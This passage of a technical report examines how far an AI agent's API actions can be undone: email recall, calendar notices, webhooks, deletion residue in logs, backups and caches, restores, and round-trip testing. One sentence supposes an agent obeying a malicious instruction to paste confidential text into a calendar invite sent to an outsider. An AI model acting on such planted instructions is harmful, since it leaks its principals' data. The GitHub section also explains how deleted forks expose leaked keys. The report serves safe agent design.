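The processing fee isn't in the table because the merchant has to look it up on the price page or in its contract. Most of the other fields describe a single payment or booking, so the reviewer can't read them when setting the agent's permissions but can write a rule that uses them. For example, a cancellation tool could request a quote, confirm it only if at least 90% of the price will return to the original form of payment, and ask a person about anything else, including a quote with no amount.

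## Sent messages and the reactions they set off

A refund can at least return the money, but no endpoint can remove a message from the memory of a customer who has read it, or from any screenshot or forwarded copy that may exist. In *Remediation*, an essay on cleaning up after AI agents, Vanlightly writes that an email read by the wrong person "can't be unread".

A provider can still remove some copies, or stop a message before it leaves.

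### Deleting, recalling and holding a message

A mail service's delete call normally removes a message only from the caller's own mailbox. If a shop's agent sends a price list to the wrong customer and then deletes the message from its Sent folder, the customer still has a copy, and the shop may have lost its record of what it sent. A program that checked the deletion by fetching the message again would get a "not found" reply and could wrongly report that the message was gone everywhere.

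Members of a chat service usually see one shared copy of a message, so deleting it can remove it from everyone's screen. But the text may already have appeared in a notification on their phones. Waghmare and Sufi point out that readers may still know what a deleted public message contained. If the agent deletes the message within two seconds, perhaps nobody saw it, but the API's response to the delete call won't show whether anyone did.

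Message recall goes further and removes the recipient's copy of an email. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes how this works in Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365. The sender starts the recall in Outlook, and the service tries for up to 24 hours to delete the original permanently from each recipient's mailbox. The result depends on where the copy is:

| Location of the copy | Can recall remove it? |
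|---|---|
| Cloud mailbox in the same organisation, unread | yes |
| Cloud mailbox in the same organisation, already read | yes, unless an administrator has turned this off |
| Mailbox on the organisation's own servers | no |
| Mailbox to which the recipient forwarded it by hand or with an inbox rule | no |
| Mailbox under a legal hold | the message still appears in searches for legal evidence |

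Recall originally worked only within the sender's organisation, for what Microsoft called "privacy and legal reasons". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) describes a new option for recalling mail from other organisations that use Microsoft 365. It is off by default, and the receiving organisation must turn it on and list the senders it allows. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) listed its status in August as "Rolling out". Senders still can't recall mail sent to a Gmail or Proton address. Whether a recall works therefore depends partly on the receiving organisation's settings, which the reviewer can't find in any endpoint list.

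A recall can also send messages. Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online* reports that people who had read a message could be confused when it silently disappeared, so Microsoft added an optional notice to recipients. The notice is off by default, according to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*. The sender always gets a report by email, and if the original was sent on behalf of a distribution list, every member gets the report.

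An agent could easily misread the outcome of an email recall. In Exchange's message trace, a log that administrators can query, a finished recall request has the status `Failed` whether or not the recall worked, because the service discards the request either way. A further query returns the actual result in its `Detail` field. Microsoft lists only versions of Outlook as places to start a recall, so an agent that works through an API may need a person to start one.

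Cancelling a message before the service sends it is much more reliable. Suppose the shop's service accepted a `send_at` time with each message and offered `DELETE /scheduled-messages/{id}`. Until that time, the message is only a record on the provider's server, so deleting it reverses the action exactly. No outside party has received anything, and the agent doesn't need to restore an old value.

The reviewer could make `POST /messages` safer by having the agent's tool hold every message for 15 minutes. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the messages during that time, and it would be a poor choice for login codes or fraud warnings. If the cancel call returns an error, the agent should assume the message has gone out until it can check.

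### Notices that the caller didn't ask for

An agent can trigger a message without calling a message endpoint. `POST /orders` may email the customer a confirmation, and `POST /orders/{id}/cancel` may email a cancellation. The second email doesn't recall the first. A customer who receives both but never placed the order may phone the shop to ask whether someone has stolen their card details.

Google's Calendar API lets callers control such notices with a parameter named `sendUpdates`. Google's *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum* gives three values for creating an event:

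- `all` notifies every guest.
- `externalOnly` notifies only guests who don't use Google Calendar.
- `none` notifies nobody.

Documentation for Google's client library in the source code of Chromium, the browser project, gives the same three values for deleting an event.

If an agent corrects a mistake by deleting a meeting and chooses `none`, the meeting could stay in the calendars of some guests who don't use Google Calendar. Google (2018) explained that some other calendar systems did not update an event's details without an email. Google also warns that using `none` when creating an event can keep it from reaching other companies' calendars, or lose it altogether for some users.

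For a guest who uses another company's calendar, the likely results are:

| `sendUpdates` at creation | `sendUpdates` at deletion | What the guest probably sees |
|---|---|---|
| `all` | `all` | an invitation, then a cancellation |
| `all` | `none` | an invitation to a meeting that may stay in the calendar |
| `none` | `all` | a cancellation of an unfamiliar meeting |
| `none` | `none` | nothing |

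Using the same value for both calls is a sensible default, since everyone who was told about the meeting is then told that it is cancelled. The agent must therefore save the value it used at creation, along with the event's identifier. It still can't be sure that no emails will be sent, because Google's *Calendar API . events* warns that the service may send some even when the caller has set an older version of the parameter to false.

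Other providers offer less control over notices. Nylas, whose API connects to several calendar services, has a yes-or-no setting. According to a reply in the Nylas forum thread *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*, turning this setting off sends `none` to Google for a Google event but produces an error for an Outlook event, because invitations sent this way always go out by email. The Nylas endpoint is the same for both, so the reviewer also has to know which calendar service the agent's account uses.

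### Webhooks and other systems

Services also notify other programs through webhooks, which are automatic requests sent when something happens, such as a new order. The owner of the receiving program registers an address, and the service sends a request there each time. Suppose the shop has registered three programs to receive a webhook for every new order. The first books a courier, the second creates an invoice and the third emails the customer a discount code for their next purchase.

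If the agent then cancels the order, the shop's service changes its own record of the order. The other programs respond only if three further conditions hold:

1. The service sends a webhook for cancellations too.
2. Each program's owner has registered to receive it.
3. Each program's developer has written code to deal with what the program did earlier.

When all three hold, each program carries out its own compensation. The first might cancel the courier for a fee, and the second might add a credit note beside the invoice. The third could cancel the discount code, but the customer would still have the email and might be annoyed when the code doesn't work.

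Some programs may even undo the reversal. Suppose another program synchronizes the shop's customer records with a sales database. If the agent deletes a customer record it created by mistake, that program may detect that the record is missing and recreate it from the database's copy. Amazon's autoscaling caused administrators a similar problem by replacing machines they had terminated by hand.

Vanlightly suggests that systems with append-only logs can retract an error by publishing a corrected event. This is a good way to tell other programs about the mistake, but a program that has already made a trade or sent an email in response to the original event still needs a way to compensate for that action.

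Since version 3.1, OpenAPI has let providers list the webhooks a service sends. The list can show the reviewer that placing an order may set off other programs, but not which ones, because each customer registers its own. The reviewer has to look in the shop's account settings and then ask whoever runs each program how it handles a cancellation. The undo contexts that Gyawali and colleagues propose would be hard to extend to webhooks because a service often replies to the agent without waiting for the receiving programs to finish.

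### Rewinding a mail server

The limits on reversing messages don't come only from weak APIs. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, had full control of a mail server and still couldn't reverse what its users had seen. They built an undo system for administrators who make mistakes, such as setting up a spam filter badly. It works in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The system restores the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the mistake.
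2. **Repair.** The administrator fixes the problem in any way they like.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats everything users and incoming mail have asked of the server since that point.

For the third step, the system keeps a log of requests such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one". Because the log records the requests and not how the server handled them, mail that a faulty filter rejected can arrive properly when the requests are run again.

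Suppose a user reads a message at 10:05. At 11:00 the administrator rewinds the server to 10:00, installs a filter that blocks the message, and replays the log. The message is now missing from a mailbox where the user remembers seeing it. If the user hadn't looked at the mailbox yet, the change would have caused no trouble. Brown and Patterson therefore ignore most differences between the original run and the replay and look for conflicts only in what users have already seen.

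To find these conflicts, the system records a copy or a short code (a hash) of what it shows each user. Let *V* be the set of messages and folders a user saw, together with their contents, and *V*′ the set that the user would see during the replay. The replay is consistent with what the user saw if

*V* ⊆ *V*′

The system therefore allows new messages to appear, but reports a conflict if a message the user saw vanishes or changes. The comparison ignores the order and dates of messages. The system also reports a conflict if a user's command, such as moving a message, worked the first time but fails during the replay.

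When the system finds a conflict, it usually puts an apology in the user's mailbox, explaining what has changed and why. If the replay has to add a message to a missing folder, the system creates a substitute inside a Lost&Found folder.

Users may also have acted on what they saw. Someone might delete a message because its text was garbled, and the repaired server might then produce a readable version. Repeating the deletion would destroy a message that the user would probably have kept. The system can cancel the deletion, tell the user, and let them decide.

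Brown and Patterson apply the same reasoning to bounces, the messages that tell a sender delivery has failed. A sender who receives one may phone the recipient instead, so the replay must not deliver the original email afterwards. To leave time for repairs, the system holds the final bounce, typically for four hours, but immediately sends a provisional notice that it will keep trying. If the administrator fixes the server within that time, the replay can deliver the email normally.

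It is less clear how well the explanations work. Brown and Patterson believed that users would accept changes that came with a good enough explanation, and noted that virus filters already replaced some messages with explanations. But their experiments measured only the system's speed and storage needs, and they left user tests for later. The confusion over silent recalls at Microsoft suggests that people want an explanation, but it doesn't show whether getting one satisfies them. Brown and Patterson also declined to attempt "unsending e-mail on the Internet", where the recipient's server belongs to someone else.

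An agent can also send a message to explain a mistake. If it has sent a customer the wrong delivery date, it can call `POST /messages` again with an apology and the right date. The reviewer can therefore record that a second call can sometimes compensate for the first. A correction works well for a wrong date if the customer reads it before acting on the first message, but it does little if the agent has sent one customer another customer's medical details.

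### Should the change or its notice decide?

Creating a calendar event is easy to reverse, but sending the invitation email that goes with it is not. The reviewer has to decide which of the two matters when judging whether the agent can undo the call.

Waghmare and Sufi judge a call that also sends a notice by its state change, if the notice is incidental. They treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the caller can delete the stored message. This convention is practical because so many business systems notify someone about each change that counting every notice would class most writes as irreversible. People would then have to approve routine calendar edits along with mass emails, and might soon stop reading the requests carefully. Most notices also only report the change, so a second notice can correct the first.

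The argument for judging an action by the notice it sends is that people act on what they read. A client who receives an invitation to a meeting in another city may book a train before the cancellation arrives. The invitation can also reveal something private, such as an event title that mentions redundancies. An incidental notice can carry as much text as a deliberate message. If an agent follows a malicious instruction to paste confidential text into an event's description and invite an outsider, the outsider receives the text just as they would by email.

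Waghmare and Sufi's convention is also hard to reconcile with their own conditions for exact restoration, which require that no outside party has seen or received the changed state. An invitation sent to a client breaks that condition, even if the agent can easily delete the event. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notices needs clearer guidance. Some of a reviewer's ratings of the tools in their registry differed from the draft ratings, partly because of assumptions about what outsiders might observe.

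*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interface for supervising agents, counts sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation. This classification fits a wrong meeting time better than a leaked document. Protective Computing's *Reversibility Boundary Table* (2026), written for an app named PainTracker, has a separate class, "Reversible with disclosure boundary", for cases where the app's own state may remain recoverable.

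It seems best for the reviewer to keep the two judgments separate. The entry for creating an event would record that the agent can delete the event, who receives a notice, and what the notice contains. A single label for the endpoint would hide differences that depend on the arguments. Creating an event with no guests sends no invitations, while creating one with an outside guest and a long description is close to sending an email. The agent's tool could create an event without asking if it has no guests, but ask a person before adding anyone from outside the company.

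## What deletion leaves behind and what restoring does not bring back

The reviewer's notes list `DELETE /customers/{id}` both as a reversal endpoint and as a write that may itself need reversing. The reviewer wants to know how much remains after deleting a record the agent should never have created, and how much a restore call would bring back if the agent deleted a record someone still needed.

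### What a successful DELETE means

*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), the current standard for web requests, defines DELETE as a request to remove the link between an address and whatever the server provides there, "rather than an expectation that the previously associated information be deleted". The server may destroy the data or keep it, depending on how the provider built the service. The standard compares DELETE to the Unix command `rm`, which removes a file's name from a folder but can leave its contents on the disk until the system needs the space.

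The standard does support pairing a create call with a delete call, and gives the example of a DELETE that undoes an earlier PUT or POST. But this guarantees little about what happens to the data. If the shop's service hides customer 17's record and answers later requests with "404 Not Found", it follows the standard just as well as a service that erases every copy.

The reply to a delete call doesn't show whether the data still exists. The HTTP standard recommends the status code 202 if the server has accepted the deletion but not yet carried it out, and 200 or 204 if it has, but the data may remain in either case. The 1997 version, which Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.7 DELETE* reproduces, was more explicit. A server could report success if it intended to delete the resource or move it to "an inaccessible location", and even then the client had no guarantee that it had done so.

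### Copies inside the provider's systems

Many services use soft deletion, marking a record as deleted and hiding it but keeping the data for a while. The pseudo-delete that Weber and colleagues wrapped around Amazon's API works the same way, except that the customer adds it rather than Amazon.

Microsoft's *Recover from deletions* describes soft deletion in Microsoft Entra, the service where organisations manage staff accounts, groups and permissions. A deleted user account keeps all its properties but is suspended, so other services can't use it. Entra erases the account after 30 days unless an administrator restores it or permanently deletes it first. To remove a mistaken account completely without waiting, an agent therefore has to make a second delete call. A program that stops at the first matching DELETE would miss this. Nobody can permanently delete an administrative unit, which is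 a container for managing part of an organisation, early.

The server may also keep a history of the calls. Varnish's *rfc9110*, a copy of the HTTP standard kept by the developers of a caching program, says a server may log each request separately and retain old revisions, even for methods such as PUT and DELETE that are safe to repeat. Entra's audit log always records a deletion. An entry might contain only a name and a time, but a service that logs the full text of each request would still have the customer's address from the original `POST /customers`.

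Backups keep the data for longer still. Suppose the shop's provider erases a soft-deleted record from its live database after *r* days and keeps each backup for *b* days. A backup made just before the erasure still contains the record, so the last copy may survive for

*r* + *b*

days after the DELETE call. With 30 days of soft deletion and 90 days of backups, that is 120 days. If the provider has to rebuild its database from one of those backups, the record could also reappear in the live service.

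The law may require a business to keep some of the data. Suppose the agent created a customer record for the wrong person and sent them an invoice. Many countries' tax laws require businesses to keep invoices for several years, usually with the customer's name and address on them. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but its third paragraph makes an exception for data a business needs to comply with a legal obligation. The exception covers only what the obligation requires, so the business might have to erase the person's newsletter settings while keeping the invoice.

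Legal disputes can also delay erasure. GitHub Enterprise Server is a version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. Its *Restoring a deleted repository* page says the server normally purges a deleted repository after 90 days, but not while a legal hold applies to the user or organization.

### Copies in caches

A cache stores recent replies so that it can answer repeated requests without contacting the server. Suppose the agent publishes a product page that shows what the shop pays its supplier, notices the mistake after ten minutes, and deletes the page. RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching* standard requires a cache to discard its copy after a successful DELETE, or to check with the server before using the copy again. This applies only to caches that the DELETE call passes through. A visitor whose requests go through a different cache could still see the supplier's price until that copy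 expires.

The agent could easily miss a cached copy that remains after the deletion. If it tries to fetch the page, its request will probably take the same route as the DELETE and return "not found". Even an expired copy can reappear, because a browser's Back button may show a page from earlier in the session.

The shop could send sensitive pages with the `no-store` directive, which tells caches not to keep them. It has to do so from the start, because adding the directive later won't remove copies already cached. The caching standard warns that `no-store` isn't a reliable or sufficient way to protect privacy, since a malicious or compromised cache might ignore it.

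### Deleted forks on GitHub

On GitHub, outsiders could still read code after its owner had deleted it. Developers usually work on someone else's project by creating a fork, their own copy of the project's repository. GitHub keeps a repository and its forks in a shared network. IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024) quotes Dylan Ayrey, the head of Truffle Security, as saying that users are likely to think of a fork as a completely separate copy.

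In *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Leon describes a test in which he forked a public repository, committed (saved) some data to the fork, and deleted the fork. He could still open the deleted commit through the original repository.

To do this, a visitor needs the commit's hash, a long code that identifies it. But GitHub also accepts a shortened hash of at least four characters if it matches only one commit. Each character has 16 possible values, so a program can easily try all 65,536 four-character codes. Leon's example needs six characters, or about 16.8 million possibilities, so guessing can be much slower. Guessing may not be necessary, though, because a public GitHub endpoint and an outside archive list commit hashes.

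Leon then looked at three frequently forked repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working API keys in deleted forks. Developers had apparently pasted a key into an example file, finished their work and deleted the fork. Three repositories chosen for their many forks can't show how common this is. Leon also works for Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, but anyone with a GitHub account could repeat his basic test.

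Leon told a large technology company that it had published an employee's private key, and the company immediately deleted the original repository. He could still open the commit containing the key through someone else's fork, even though that fork had never copied the commit.

Leon reported his findings to GitHub and concluded from its documentation that the behaviour was deliberate. It had apparently not changed by July 2026, when GitHub's *Forks* still warned that commits can remain accessible in the network after someone deletes a fork. Leon made the stronger claim that the data stays available "forever" as long as one fork exists.

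Leon recommends replacing a leaked key so that the old one stops working. The service that issued the key provides the call for this, so a program that searches only GitHub's endpoints for a reversal would not find it. If an agent instead commits a list of customers' home addresses, no service can replace the addresses.

### What two providers restore

A retained copy helps someone who deleted the wrong thing, because a restore call can bring back only what the provider kept. The table compares a GitHub repository with several kinds of Entra object. The Entra rows are based on Microsoft's documentation in June 2024, and Microsoft may have changed the list of recoverable objects since.

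| Deleted object | What comes back | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repository on GitHub's website | the repository's contents | team permissions |
| Repository on GitHub Enterprise Server | the repository | team permissions, files attached to releases, its place in the fork network |
| Entra user | all properties, including the object ID, group memberships, roles and licences | nothing listed |
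| Microsoft 365 group in Entra | all properties, including the object ID, memberships and licences | nothing listed |
| Other kinds of group in Entra | nothing | the whole group, which an administrator must create again |

A program could easily confuse the objects in the last two rows. Entra's log records "Delete group" for both, and Microsoft advises administrators to keep their own record of each group's type. An agent with permission to delete groups might therefore make some mistakes that an administrator can correct in a minute and others that even Microsoft can't reverse.

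GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository* gives instructions for restoring a repository through the website, so an agent that can delete one through the API may need a person to bring it back. A deleted repository can take up to an hour to become available for restoration, and an agent or administrator who checks immediately might wrongly conclude that it is lost. If other repositories remain in its fork network, the owner can't restore it without contacting GitHub's support staff. Those forks can also keep the deleted code accessible to outsiders.

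In July 2025, GitHub said that its website did not restore team permissions or release attachments, and that restored issues would lose their labels. The current page mentions only team permissions. GitHub may have fixed the other problems or just shortened the page.

GitHub restored a repository belonging to the TEI (Text Encoding Initiative, which maintains a standard for digital texts), but download links for the attachments on its release page returned errors, according to an exchange on a TEI mailing list. Checking only that the repository was back would not have revealed the problem. GitHub's support staff replied that the errors were expected and that the project would have to upload the files again.

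Some calls delete things that their names don't indicate. When someone removes a colleague's access to a private repository, GitHub also deletes the colleague's forks of it. Granting access again restores the permission but may not bring back the forks or any work that existed only in them.

### Identifiers, permissions and links

After Entra permanently deletes an account, a customer can recreate it only from its own records or a backup. Quest and Keepit sell software that does this, and their manuals describe what the software can't recover.

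According to Quest, a permanently deleted object gets a new object ID when the software restores it. The account may have the same name, email address and job title as before, but other systems may still refer to the old ID. If a document store gives access to user 4821 and the restored account is user 9377, the employee can't open the files. If a shop recreates customer 17 under a new number, old orders still belong to customer 17 unless someone moves them.

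Permissions and memberships can also be incomplete. Quest doesn't restore custom roles. Keepit's *Restore an Entra ID user* lists several limits:

- The software can't restore membership of distribution groups or mail-enabled security groups, because Microsoft's API doesn't allow it.
- It doesn't restore the user's authentication methods, which are the ways they prove their identity when signing in.
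- A permanently deleted user can't sign in until an administrator resets their password.

Keepit marks a restore as incomplete if it had to skip a group membership. An agent that checked only whether the account existed would overlook the missing membership.

Keepit's *What happens when I restore an Entra ID object?* explains that the software can restore an object's link to another object only if the other object still exists. If an agent deletes a group and then one of its members, a person repairing the damage should restore the member first. Otherwise, the group would come back without that member.

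Restoring an older copy can also undo correct changes. Commvault's *Restore Behavior in Azure Active Directory* (Azure Active Directory is Entra's former name) gives the example of a role whose members were Sally, Michael and Phil at the time of a backup. Michael later leaves the role, and Steve and Cindy join it. Restoring the backup brings Michael back and removes Steve and Cindy. If the agent's only mistake was removing Michael, adding him again would fix it without affecting the others.

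### Schedules and missed events

Restoring a record can bring back every field without triggering the actions that were skipped while it was deleted. Suppose the shop sends each customer a reminder before their subscription renews. The agent deletes a customer record on Monday, the reminder job runs on Tuesday, and someone restores the record on Thursday. The record is the same as it was on Monday, but the customer never received the reminder.

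If a reminder came due while the customer's record was deleted, what happens after the record is restored depends on how the developer wrote the job. A job that looks for reminders due that day will never send the missed one, while a job that looks for any unsent reminder will send it late, perhaps after the renewal has gone through. A service might also cancel a customer's scheduled jobs when it deletes the record and not recreate them when it restores the record, so someone would have to set up the schedule by hand.

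Webhooks can cause similar gaps. If the shop's sales database deletes its copy of the customer on Monday, it won't be notified that the customer is back unless the restore call also triggers a webhook. The reviewer can ask the provider which events a restore triggers, and should add any job that ran between the deletion and the restore to the list of things to check.

### Who is affected

The same leftover can be trivial to one person and serious for another:

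| What remains or is missing | Who can probably ignore it | Who probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| a log entry containing the record's text | someone who corrected a typing error | someone who uploaded private data by mistake |
| a soft-deleted copy | someone removing test records | a person who asked the shop to erase their data |
| an invoice kept for tax purposes | a customer who really bought something | a person whose details the agent used by mistake |
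| a page in a cache | a shop that published a sale a day early | a shop that published its supplier's prices |
| a new identifier | staff who look up customers by name | the developer of a program that stored the old identifier |
| missing team permissions | a developer working alone | colleagues who have lost access to their code |
| a missed reminder | a customer with no renewal that week | a customer who meant to cancel before renewal |

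As with calendar invitations, how well deletion reverses a call depends largely on what the call contained. If the agent creates a customer record with a misspelled name, `DELETE /customers/{id}` probably reverses the mistake well enough. If it pastes someone's bank details into the notes field, deleting the record hides it but may leave the details in logs and backups. The reviewer could let the agent create records from a few harmless fields and require approval before it submits free text or uploads a file.

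## Testing a reversal by running it

Documentation can leave the reviewer unsure whether a cancel call puts the goods back in stock, or whether a restored record keeps its old number. If the provider offers a test account, the reviewer can make the calls and find out. In a round-trip test, the reviewer runs an operation and then its reversal, and compares the state of the service before the operation with its state after the reversal.

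Designers of shared document editors have long needed a similar rule. *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) lists three properties from earlier research that a correct undo should have. The first matches the equation given earlier for an exact reversal. The other two concern undo when other operations are involved, which a simple round trip doesn't cover.

### The procedure

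1. Write down the projection, meaning the properties that the reversal must restore.
2. Read everything the API lets the test account read, and save it.
3. Run the forward operation and save the reply.
4. Read everything again to confirm that the operation changed something.
5. Run the reversal, using only information that an agent would have at that point.
6. Wait for any background jobs to finish, then read everything a third time.
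7. Compare the first and last readings, and drop any differences outside the projection.

Let *s*₀ be the state of the service at the start and *s*₂ its state after the reversal. If *r* gives the part of a state that the tester can read, and *P* keeps only the properties in the projection, the reversal passes when

*P*(*r*(*s*₂)) = *P*(*r*(*s*₀))

A reversal can pass the test and still leave residue, either because the API doesn't show it or because the reviewer chose to ignore it. The projection comes first in the procedure because a reviewer who has already seen the differences may be tempted to exclude from the comparison whatever the reversal failed to restore.

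The fourth step guards against an empty pass, such as "reversing" a call that switched off a newsletter setting that was already off.

Some fields, such as the current time, change on their own. The reviewer can find them by reading everything twice, with no other calls in between and a wait as long as the real test would take. Fields that differ need separate treatment, but the reviewer shouldn't automatically ignore them, because a field that matters, such as a stock count, might also change for unrelated reasons.

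### An order that comes back as "cancelled"

The shop's eight endpoints include no read call, so a tester who used only the documented API would have nothing to compare. Suppose the provider adds calls that read orders, products and customers. The reviewer orders one lamp from the test account, cancels the order, and records these values:

| Property | Before | After the order | After the cancellation |
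|---|---|---|---|
| status of order 17 | no such order | `open` | `cancelled` |
| number of orders listed | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| lamps in stock | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| customer's `last_order_at` | 3 March | 9 June | 9 June |

The cancellation passes if the projection contains only the stock count and the number of open orders. It fails if order 17 has to be absent, because the service keeps the order and changes its status.

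The difference could matter to the customer. Suppose the shop gives a discount to first-time customers but counts cancelled orders when it checks who qualifies. If the agent placed an order for a new customer by mistake, that customer would lose the discount, even though the shop cancelled the order and has the lamp back. A reviewer who knows about the discount would include the number of listed orders in the projection, and the same cancellation would then fail the test. The notes should therefore record the projection along with the result.

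### What API testing tools already check

Several bug-finding tools run part of a round trip automatically. *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs* adds a "use-after-free" check to RESTler, the fuzzer that links calls by their identifiers. The check tests whether a resource can still be used after it has been deleted. After RESTler runs a DELETE, the checker puts the deleted object's identifier into another request that needs an object of that type. The response should be an error code in the 400s. An exhaustive mode tries every such request.

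In one Azure service, the checker deleted a resource and then tried to create another resource inside it. The service should have returned "404 Not Found", but it returned "500 Internal Server Error", which meant that its own code had failed. Atlidakis and Godefroid describe tests on nearly a dozen Microsoft cloud services, most of which had about a handful of new bugs. About a third of the bugs broke this rule or one of three related ones. The services' owners fixed all the bugs.

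The testing tool Schemathesis has a similar check, which requires a 404 after a successful DELETE. The check runs only when the tool has links between the operations.

Sahin and Arcuri's *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (2026) adds a read before the deletion. Their tool, EvoMaster, sends a GET, a DELETE and the same GET again, and reports a fault if all three succeed. The first GET confirms that the record existed. All three calls use the same credentials, so the tool is less likely to mistake a permission error for a successful deletion.

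In tests on 36 open-source APIs, EvoMaster found an average of about 13 faulty delete endpoints per run, all in three of the APIs. About half were in WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training application. The true number could be higher, because EvoMaster skips an endpoint if it never gets a DELETE to succeed or if the API has no matching GET. On average, it got a successful reply from 65% of an API's endpoints.

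These checks would be little help with the shop's order. They start from a DELETE request, while the shop cancels orders and issues refunds through POST. The same rule would also be wrong for cancellation, because a correctly cancelled order should still be readable. The checks also test only whether the deleted object is still accessible, so a service that hides the record but keeps the data would pass.

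Another rule from Atlidakis and Godefroid suggests a better way to find residue. When a create call fails, the object must not count towards the user's quota, and its name must still be available. The reviewer can check the same two things after a successful deletion. If the shop's service refuses to create a new customer with the deleted customer's email address, it has kept some record of the deleted customer.

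EvoMaster also shows how a program can choose a projection without knowing what the fields mean. To test whether repeating a PUT changes anything further, it compares only numbers, booleans and list lengths. It ignores text because timestamps and similar fields often differ for harmless reasons. In the lamp example, this rule would catch the list growing from 16 orders to 17 but miss the new `last_order_at` if the API returned the date as text.

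Other tools generate the before-and-after comparison. In *Exploring Behaviours of RESTful APIs in an Industrial Setting*, Karlsson, Jongeling and colleagues (2023) build sequences that start and end with the same GET and look for cases where the two replies differ, which is evidence that the calls in between changed the state. A round-trip test could use the same kind of sequence and require the replies to match. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) derives before-and-after tests from the API description. In one example, the test reads a pet's record, updates its status and reads it again.

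### Experiments with Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi ran round trips on tools that let agents use the version-control program Git and the database engine SQLite. They tested six tools in 16 scenarios, with two sample texts per scenario, for a total of 32 observations. They repeated the whole test and got the same results.

Both programs ran on a local computer, so the experimenters could read much more of the state than an API usually exposes. For Git, they compared the latest commit on the branch, the changes staged for the next commit, the working files, and the markers that Git keeps during an unfinished merge. They left out Git's internal logs and objects that no branch uses. For SQLite, they compared the tables and rows but not the layout of the database file.

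| Forward operation and situation | Reversal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| commit, in ordinary use | soft reset | measured state restored |
| commit that completes a merge | soft reset | merge markers lost |
| commit, followed by a colleague's commit | soft reset | colleague's commit removed from the branch, agent's commit kept |
| unstage a fully staged file | stage it again | measured state restored |
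| unstage a partly staged file | stage it again | a different version staged |
| create an ordinary table | drop it | measured state restored |
| create a table with automatic row numbering | drop it | internal table left behind |
| create a table, to which someone adds a row | drop it | starting state restored, new row lost |

A soft reset, the documented way to undo a commit with this tool, moves the branch back by one commit without changing the files. It worked in ordinary use, even when the staged version of a file differed from the working version. After a merge, it restored the files and the branch but not the markers Git uses to recognize a merge in progress, so committing again would create an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch.

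When a colleague had committed after the agent, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, because it refers to "the commit before the latest one" and not to a particular commit. The colleague's file stayed on disk. An API with an "undo last change" endpoint could fail in the same way. When Waghmare and Sufi added a check that the agent's commit was still the latest, the procedure left the branch unchanged and kept the colleague's work.

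In another test, sending SQLite's `ROLLBACK` command after the update tool had returned did not undo the database update, because the tool had already committed the change. A program that matched operations by name would probably have paired the update with `ROLLBACK`.

### Changes made after the mistake

A round-trip test can pass even when the reversal destroys someone's work, as happened with the row a colleague added to the new table. Dropping the table deleted that row, but the database still matched its starting state exactly because the table had not existed then.

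Waghmare and Sufi studied this problem in more detail with text files. An agent edited a file, and in some cases someone else edited it afterwards. The experimenters then tried one of three recovery policies:

- The snapshot policy writes back the whole saved file.
- The guarded policy writes back the saved file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit.
- The merge policy compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

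They used four versions of the file, with different characters and line endings, in four situations. With three policies, that made 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 observations. All four versions gave the same results:

| Situation | Snapshot | Guarded | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| no later edit | restores the file | restores the file | restores the file |
| later edit in another paragraph | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
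| later edit on the same line | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |
| no saved copy available | agent's edit blocked | agent's edit blocked | agent's edit blocked |

The last row accounts for 12 of the 48 observations and doesn't test recovery, because the agent never made its edit. In the other rows, the guarded policy never lost anyone's work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever someone had edited the file since, so a person would have to fix it.

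Returning to the starting state is therefore the wrong goal once someone else has made a change. Let *a* be the agent's mistake, *b* the later work and *u* the reversal. A basic round-trip test checks that *u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. With later work, the desired result is

*u*(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*)

After the reversal, the state should be what the later work would have produced without the agent's action. To test this, the reviewer can have a second test user make a legitimate change before the reversal runs, then check that the change is still there afterwards. Sometimes no such state exists because the later work depends on the agent's action. For example, if the second user added a row to a table that the agent created, someone has to decide whether to keep the table or move the row elsewhere.

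The same policy choice arises with the shop's customer records. Suppose an agent changes customer 17's address by mistake, and a staff member then corrects the customer's phone number. Writing back the whole record saved before the agent's change would restore the old address, but also the wrong phone number. Sending a PATCH with only the old address would keep the corrected phone number.

If the member of staff has also corrected the address, the agent should leave it alone. Waghmare and Sufi reversed an update in SQLite only if the row had not changed since. If someone had edited the row, the reverse update matched no rows and the later value was preserved. Some web APIs offer a similar safeguard through the `If-Match` header, which makes the server refuse an update if the record has changed since the caller read it. This is safer than checking the record and then writing to it, because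 someone could change the record between the two calls.

Waghmare and Sufi did not test that gap in their experiments. They ran all the edits one at a time, on local files and databases that no outsider could see, and did not test crashes, expired undo windows, changed permissions or live services. Because they chose the scenarios to probe particular claims, the results don't show how often reversals fail in general.

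### Choosing the starting states

One successful round trip isn't enough, because it tests only the state in which it runs. The commit that worked in ordinary use, for example, failed after a merge. The planning method described earlier instead checks every relevant state of a model.

Browsers gave a similar result. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box and reopened it, the text came back in their Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari. All three lost text in a rich editor, which supports formatting. The setups differed in other ways, so the browsers may not explain why the results differed.

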